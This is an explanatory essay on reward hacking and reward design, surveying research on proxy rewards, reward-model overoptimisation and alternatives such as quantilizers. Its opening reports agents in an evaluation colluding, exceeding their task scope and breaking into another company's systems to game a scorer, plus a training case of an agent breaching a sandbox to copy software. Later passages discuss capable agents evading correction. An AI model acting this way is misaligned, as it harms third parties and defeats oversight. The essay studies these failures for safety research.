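In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation tested hacking skills by requiring each agent to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined an attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. They joined anyway because they expected the results to help with cheating in general and because they were inclined to help their peers.

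METR inferred that the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already found a way to produce the hidden text, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

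There was also no reward on offer, because an evaluation does not train the model. If narrow rewards contributed to the behaviour, they did so earlier, by shaping the agents' habits during training. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, but OpenAI did, by searching its training records afterwards.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. In one training example of reward hacking, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke through the barrier around the original, copied it, and received a high reward. Elaborate cheating like this became more common over a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the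 attack.

We would expect this pattern from a narrow reward. The reward measured only whether the copy matched, not how the agent made it, so breaking in earned the same score as honest work and was sometimes easier. OpenAI says only that reinforcing such behaviour may have contributed to the incident. Nobody has retrained the model without those rewards to see whether it would have behaved differently.

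Other causes clearly mattered. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Weak containment determined how far they could get, since the same habits would have done little damage in an environment they couldn't escape.

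OpenAI traces the habit of communicating, by contrast, to training in which agents were supposed to work together, and says some agents carried it over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. By the end, some were taking risks that would probably make them fail their own task in order to gather information for the others. Neither an agent that cared only about its own score nor one that simply did its task would do this.

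OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model would attack infrastructure during this evaluation. The instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. They don't undo what rewards have taught the model, so most of the difference must come from the setting in which it works. Even with this reduction, failures could add up over many runs. If a model misbehaved in one run in 100 without these protections and one in 10,000 with them, a million runs would still include 100 failures.

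## Should designers reward broad values instead, or stop maximising a reward?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to prefer a broad reward to a narrow one, although they write that rewards must encode broad human values "or risk being hacked". Under the theorem, a reward that captures nearly all of people's values is as hackable as a count of clean plates. So is a reward learned from people's judgements, unless it ranks every policy exactly as their values do.

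The case for a broader reward must rest on how much that reward disagrees with people's values, which the angle θ measures. When a reward covers one of 100 equally valued things that the robot can change independently, θ is 84 degrees, and 47% of the small random changes that raise the reward make life worse. Covering 90 of them reduces θ to 18 degrees and the share of harmful changes to 10%. Breadth clearly helps with small changes, but it helps less reliably when an agent optimises hard.

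### How far can developers optimise a learned reward?

In practice, the closest thing to a broad reward is a reward model, a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of replies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises one. Asking people to judge every reply would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices. They then optimised a language model against each small model and checked the results with the large one.

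The true score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. When the language model wrote n replies and kept the one that the small reward model liked best, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. In the second, the score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

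Random error alone would not produce this fall. If the small model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising it would waste some effort on the noise, but the true score would keep rising.

Larger reward models and more data both helped, although the reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is more encouraging than the results of Pan and colleagues, whose more capable agents did worse on several flawed rewards. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model.

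Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much additional feedback is worth. Suppose the true values of all possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of replies is relevant to any given prompt. A set of M comparisons mentions at most 2M replies and reveals nothing about the others, so a language model can do no better than pick the best relevant reply that the data mention. On average, this improves on an uninformed choice by at most

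σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A limit of K on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at σ√(2K), and the lower cap applies.

If one reply in a thousand is relevant, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations. With 30 million comparisons the cap is 4.7, so a hundred times as much feedback raises the cap by about 30%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a tighter limit wastes some of the data and a looser one risks over-optimising.

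The derivation unrealistically assumes that the values of different replies are independent, and p is only a crude measure of how well feedback carries over between prompts. Even so, the formula using the square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons.

Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in these methods too. The reinforcement learning formula above also fits these results, which were measured using GPT-4's judgements in place of people's.

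### Feedback that confuses means with ends

More feedback cannot correct a misunderstanding of what the feedback means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice looks the same whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes them but eats them to stay healthy. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case, but look for healthier ice cream in the second.

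Designers usually learn a reward by showing people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assuming that they choose the clip with more reward. But people also think about what each clip will lead to. Marklund and colleagues modelled people who do this, and proved that if each clip shows a single step from the same starting point, the learned reward for a state is its long-run value plus a constant, even with unlimited data. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, so the agent is rewarded for preparations as well as results.

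A small mixture can be enough to ruin the outcome. We can adapt their three-state example to a household robot that helps to give dinner parties. Ordinary days are worth 0, and on each one the robot has a 1% chance of arranging a dinner if it tries. If it succeeds, a day of preparation worth −1 follows, then a dinner worth 20, and then ordinary days return. The robot can also keep preparing and never hold the dinner. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives preparation +1 instead of −1.

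| What the robot does | True reward per day | Learned reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Never arranges anything | 0 | 0 |
| Arranges, prepares, holds the dinner, starts again | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Prepares for ever | −1 | 1 |

The robot that maximises the learned reward prepares forever, which is the worst it could do. Yet the two rewards are only about 5 degrees apart, measured by the time the robot spends in each state. The angle measures how often small changes go wrong, but it is a poor guide to where full optimisation ends.

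Marklund and colleagues proved this only for their three-state world. They expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to return to and the states that prepare for them are easy to stay in. Those conditions are common in ordinary life, but nobody has shown how often they would spoil a reward in practice. The example does show that a nearly correct broad reward can be far from safe.

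### Can designers write a better reward by hand?

Neth's dilemma is that nobody can write down broad utility functions and narrow ones eventually fail. Designers might instead require only that an AI system's preferences satisfy the axioms of rational choice, which guarantee that it has some utility function. Neth answers that such a system "could still kill everyone", because the axioms don't restrict what it prefers.

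A more practical response is to write narrow rewards more carefully. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure for non-experts. The designer of a self-driving car might begin with "avoid traffic" and "drive smoothly", then ask why each one matters until the list contains only basic aims, such as saving time and keeping passengers comfortable. The designer then chooses measurable stand-ins for those aims, such as trip duration and peak acceleration. An algorithm uses a diagram of which stand-ins cause which to drop any that add nothing. The reward is a weighted sum of the rest, and the designer sets the weights by answering "would you rather" questions about invented trips. Each answer rules out a large share of the remaining possible weights, so the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

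This procedure should prevent many careless mistakes, but it will miss any aim that nobody thinks of, and it relies on every aim having a measurable stand-in. Where an agent could game a measure, Shi and Knox suggest adding more measures, so that gaming them all at once would require roughly the right behaviour. The result is a better reward but still a narrow one, and all the values in it come from the person answering the questions.

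### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had the agent treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer expects a robot to cross only grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The real terrain also contains lava, which the reward doesn't cover. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into the lava.

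Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to choose rewards that would work well in the environment the designer had in mind. In symbols, the probability of writing a reward is proportional to

exp(β · V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward would produce in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at the job. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the possible true ones. With no lava in the original environment, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the written reward, and knows that it has learned nothing.

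It then plans cautiously, scoring each route by the worst of the plausible rewards. Suppose a dishwashing robot's designer had a home without pets in mind, and the robot now meets a cat. As far as the robot knows, stepping on the cat could be worth −5, 0 or +5. If stepping on the cat would let it wash 11 plates instead of 10, at one point per plate, its worst-case score is 6 for stepping on the cat and 10 for going around, so it goes around.

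This caution can provide a guarantee even if the reward can be hacked. Suppose the robot scores every policy relative to a trusted reference policy, so the reference always scores zero. The highest worst-case score is then at least zero, because the robot can always choose the reference policy. If the true reward is among the candidates, a policy's true score is never below its worst-case score, so the policy with the highest worst-case score does at least as well as the reference policy.

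In grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test map, the cautious robots entered it much less often than robots that took their reward literally. They also coped with a form of reward hacking in which lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. They did this by heading for terrain that both sensors read as the target. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into familiar types. The robot then had to find a reward, based on its raw sensor readings, that matched behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, and also work out how uncertain to be about that reward.

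The method needs less knowledge of values than a complete reward would, but it needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. It also needs information about which environment the designer had in mind. If the designer was picturing a home with a cat, and the written reward would have led the robot to step on it, the robot would take the reward as evidence that the designer didn't mind. The main weakness is that a robot this cautious avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead.

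### Limits and penalties

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the narrow reward and adds limits. For instance, the agent maximises clean plates subject to a cap on the expected number of broken glasses. In the original dishwashing example, each quick wash breaks one glass, and visit counts add up to 10. With a cap of one broken glass, the best permitted policy does one quick wash and nine careful ones. Its narrow return is 11 and its broad return is 8, compared with a broad return of −10 without the cap.

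With a cap on broken glasses, the designer doesn't have to decide how many plates a glass is worth. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward usually can't express this kind of constraint. But the designer still has to measure the harms and list them all, since a cap on broken glasses doesn't protect a cat.

The rewards also remain hackable within the cap, because the permitted policies contain an open set. One quick wash, eight careful washes and one wait earn 10 on the narrow reward and 7 on the broad one, while nine and a half careful washes and half a wait earn 9.5 on both. Capping an average also permits rare disasters. A robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a thousand glasses breaks one on average.

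Side-effect penalties are meant to cover harms that nobody listed. The agent loses points for any change it makes to the world, so a robot has a reason to leave a cat alone even if its designer never thought about cats. The designer still has to choose a baseline and a way to measure change, and both choices involve some value judgements.

If a penalty for side effects measures change from the state of the house when the robot started work, the robot gains by stopping its owner from moving the furniture. If it measures change from what would have happened had the robot done nothing, putting out a kitchen fire counts as a large side effect. A penalty only for irreversible changes would apply to broken glasses and not to moved chairs, but it would also discourage boiling an egg, because that can't be reversed either.

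The strength of the penalty also matters. If it is too weak, the robot can still gain by making large changes to the home, as long as they earn it enough reward for clean plates. A penalty that is too strong makes the robot stand still. The task reward minus the penalty is itself a reward, so the theorem still applies. Designers would use a penalty because most large, unplanned changes to a home are probably bad, which is a reasonable assumption but unproven.

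### Imitation

An agent can also learn without a reward, by copying what people do. The designer collects demonstrations and trains the agent to choose each action with the same probability a person would. Nobody has to explain why people step around the cat, because the demonstrations show them doing it.

Imitation needs good demonstrators because it also passes on their faults. Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment by training GPT-4o to imitate insecure code. Small errors can also accumulate. If a robot has a 1% chance of departing from the demonstrated behaviour at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. It may then be in a situation that no demonstration covered.

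The biggest drawback of training on demonstrations is that it limits ability, because people can't demonstrate what they don't know how to do. Developers therefore return to rewarding outcomes, such as a cured disease or a correct proof.

Language models learn first by predicting text that people wrote, so much of their behaviour already comes from imitation. Steven Byrnes, who researches alignment for reinforcement learning agents, thinks this is why a chatbot's apparent kindness is some evidence that it really behaves well. In the essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes warns that apparent kindness would be worthless as evidence for agents that learn mainly from their own rewards.

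### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a compromise between imitation and maximisation. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks the actions by the proxy reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the actions' base probabilities. Skalse and colleagues credit the idea to Taylor (2016) and list it among the alternatives to maximising a reward.

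The guarantee takes one line to prove. An action outside the top fraction gets probability zero, and an action inside it gets its base probability divided by q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected amount of any harm can't rise by more than that factor:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the base.

Suppose a person would cause a disaster once in a million tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most once in 10,000 tries, however inaccurately the proxy scores disasters. Keeping the best of n replies gives a similar guarantee because it makes no reply more than n times as likely, so the limit is the same when n = 100.

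The designer only has to know that the base rarely takes harmful actions, not which actions are harmful. But if people caused the disaster once in 100 tries, the bound would allow the quantilizer to cause it every time. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. An agent that makes 10,000 such choices could cause one disaster on average, compared with 0.01 for a person making as many.

A quantilizer's safety depends on whether it chooses whole plans or single steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, each of which a person makes once in 100 times, and the quantilizer can make any option it chooses among up to 100 times as likely. If it chooses among whole plans, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. If it chooses each step separately, the disaster can become certain, because each of the three steps can become 100 times as likely.

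The limit that prevents harm also restricts what the agent can achieve. If a person would take an action once in a billion tries, an agent with q at 0.01 would take it at most once in 10 million, even if it would cure a disease. A smaller q allows better results but weakens the guarantee in proportion.

### Correcting the reward along the way

Designers usually fix a bad reward after seeing what it produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this process. The method keeps the designer's original reward and learns a correction to add to it:

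1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show a person what this policy does, next to what a reference policy does, and ask which is better.
3. Adjust the correction to fit all the answers so far, and start again.

The method discourages changes to the original reward where it already matched the person's judgement. Where the two disagreed, the method is biased towards lowering the score of the worse behaviour rather than raising the score of the better one, because designers usually err by rewarding bad behaviour too highly.

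The researchers tested the repair method in four simulators also used by Laidlaw and colleagues: traffic, the pandemic, diabetes and the tomato garden. In all four, the repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference policy. Within the number of comparisons tested, they also matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. The method still worked when the reference policy was an untrained network.

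In these tests, a program that knew the true reward supplied the answers. A real person would have to compare whole runs, which last 5,760 steps in the diabetes simulator. In that simulator, training long enough on the repaired reward made patients worse off again. The paper also proves that the repaired reward is unhackable once the trained policy stops changing, but only for two policies, the trained one and the reference one. The proof assumes error-free answers.

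Neth considers a looser version of the same approach, in which people optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. They need to know only whether life is improving, not by how much or why. Even this can be hard to tell if the harm takes years to appear or has another cause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more exact scheme always optimises the features that currently matter most and least per unit of resource and holds the others fixed. It reaches the best possible state in their model, but Neth points out that anyone who could measure all of that would hardly need a proxy.

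David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, have proposed letting users steer the reward continually. In their example, quoted in Byrnes's essay, a user might ask for better fitness, and the system would build a reward from heart rate, sleep and step counts. It would then adjust that reward over time based on the user's satisfaction.

Byrnes's first objection is that such a reward is easy to game, for example by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. The deeper objection is that a capable agent could evade correction. Training an agent, looking at what it does and fixing the reward works well today, and Byrnes expects it to keep working for a while. But an agent good enough at planning would treat correction as an obstacle and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until the designers could no longer intervene. This assumes that training produces an agent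 with lasting goals of its own, which Turner's argument about rewards gives some reason to doubt. If training does produce such an agent, every method in this group fails once the agent can plan that well, which is when designers most need the method to work.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that any fixed statement of values will stop fitting the world as AI changes it. Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval. If users later come to trust the assistant like a friend, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and that approval would still count as consent under the original rule. Spizzirri concludes that a specification has to stay open to revision, although fixed ones are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor.

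Spizzirri argues partly from the view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single score could rank them. That may be true, but a reward could still get easier choices right, such as whether to step on the cat. The point about a changing world is stronger. If both authors are right, designers of highly autonomous agents will need to keep correcting the agents but can't count on being able to.

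### Checking the policy instead of the reward

Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to find a policy "in a safe and controlled setting", then validating that policy before deploying it. This fits their theorem, because a hackable reward may well produce a good policy. Hackability concerns every pair of policies an agent could follow, but a developer deciding whether to release a robot has to judge only the one that training produced.

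Testing the policy still requires someone who can recognise bad behaviour, so broad values enter through the testers' judgement. The testers don't have to write those values down, which makes testing much easier than designing a broad reward.

Rare failures are the main difficulty. If a robot gets through 3,000 independent test evenings without an accident, its owner can be 95% confident that it causes accidents on fewer than one evening in 1,000. The same confidence in a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million accident-free evenings. The tests must also resemble real use. In Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, safety training on ordinary chats made a model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent, so tests on chats alone would not have revealed the problem.

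If developers change the policy whenever it fails a test and then rerun the test, the test becomes another proxy reward. Keeping some tests out of this loop helps, as long as the developers are willing to abandon a policy that fails any of those tests.

### What AI companies do

Companies that train language models combine narrow and broad objectives. In coding and mathematics, a program can often check the result, so the model earns reward for passing tests or reaching the right answer. This avoids using a reward model that the language model could learn to exploit. For other tasks, developers use people's judgements and written principles. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and both use these documents in training. Developers can turn principles into examples for the model to imitate, or have another model grade replies against them.

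Companies need to check an agent's actions as well as its results. An OpenAI agent earned a high reward by breaking through a barrier to copy software, because the automatic check looked only at the copy. A grader that read the agent's actions and applied a rule against breaking in could have marked it down.

How much a penalty for cheating helps depends on how often the grader detects cheating. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, cheating always passes, and the grader deducts 1 point whenever it detects cheating. If it detects half of all cheating, cheating earns 0.5 points on average. A model that can solve 80% of problems honestly scores higher by doing so. On harder problems, where it can solve only 20% honestly, cheating scores higher unless the grader detects more than 80% of it. Developers could raise the penalty, but that would also make false accusations more harmful and increase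 the incentive to hide cheating.

The principles leave choices open. Spizzirri observes that an instruction to be helpful and harmless does not settle what to do when the two conflict, so the model or its grader has to decide each case.

Adding a score for following principles to the task score addresses the most obvious fault of a narrow reward, which is that it gives no weight to anything outside the task. The total can still be hacked, because it is a single number that differs from what people value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* applies its warning about fixed outcome-based objectives to this mixture of tests, human feedback and constitutions, but the warning concerns agents that optimise such a score almost perfectly. Today's models also carry habits from the text they imitated, and good habits protect values that neither score measures.
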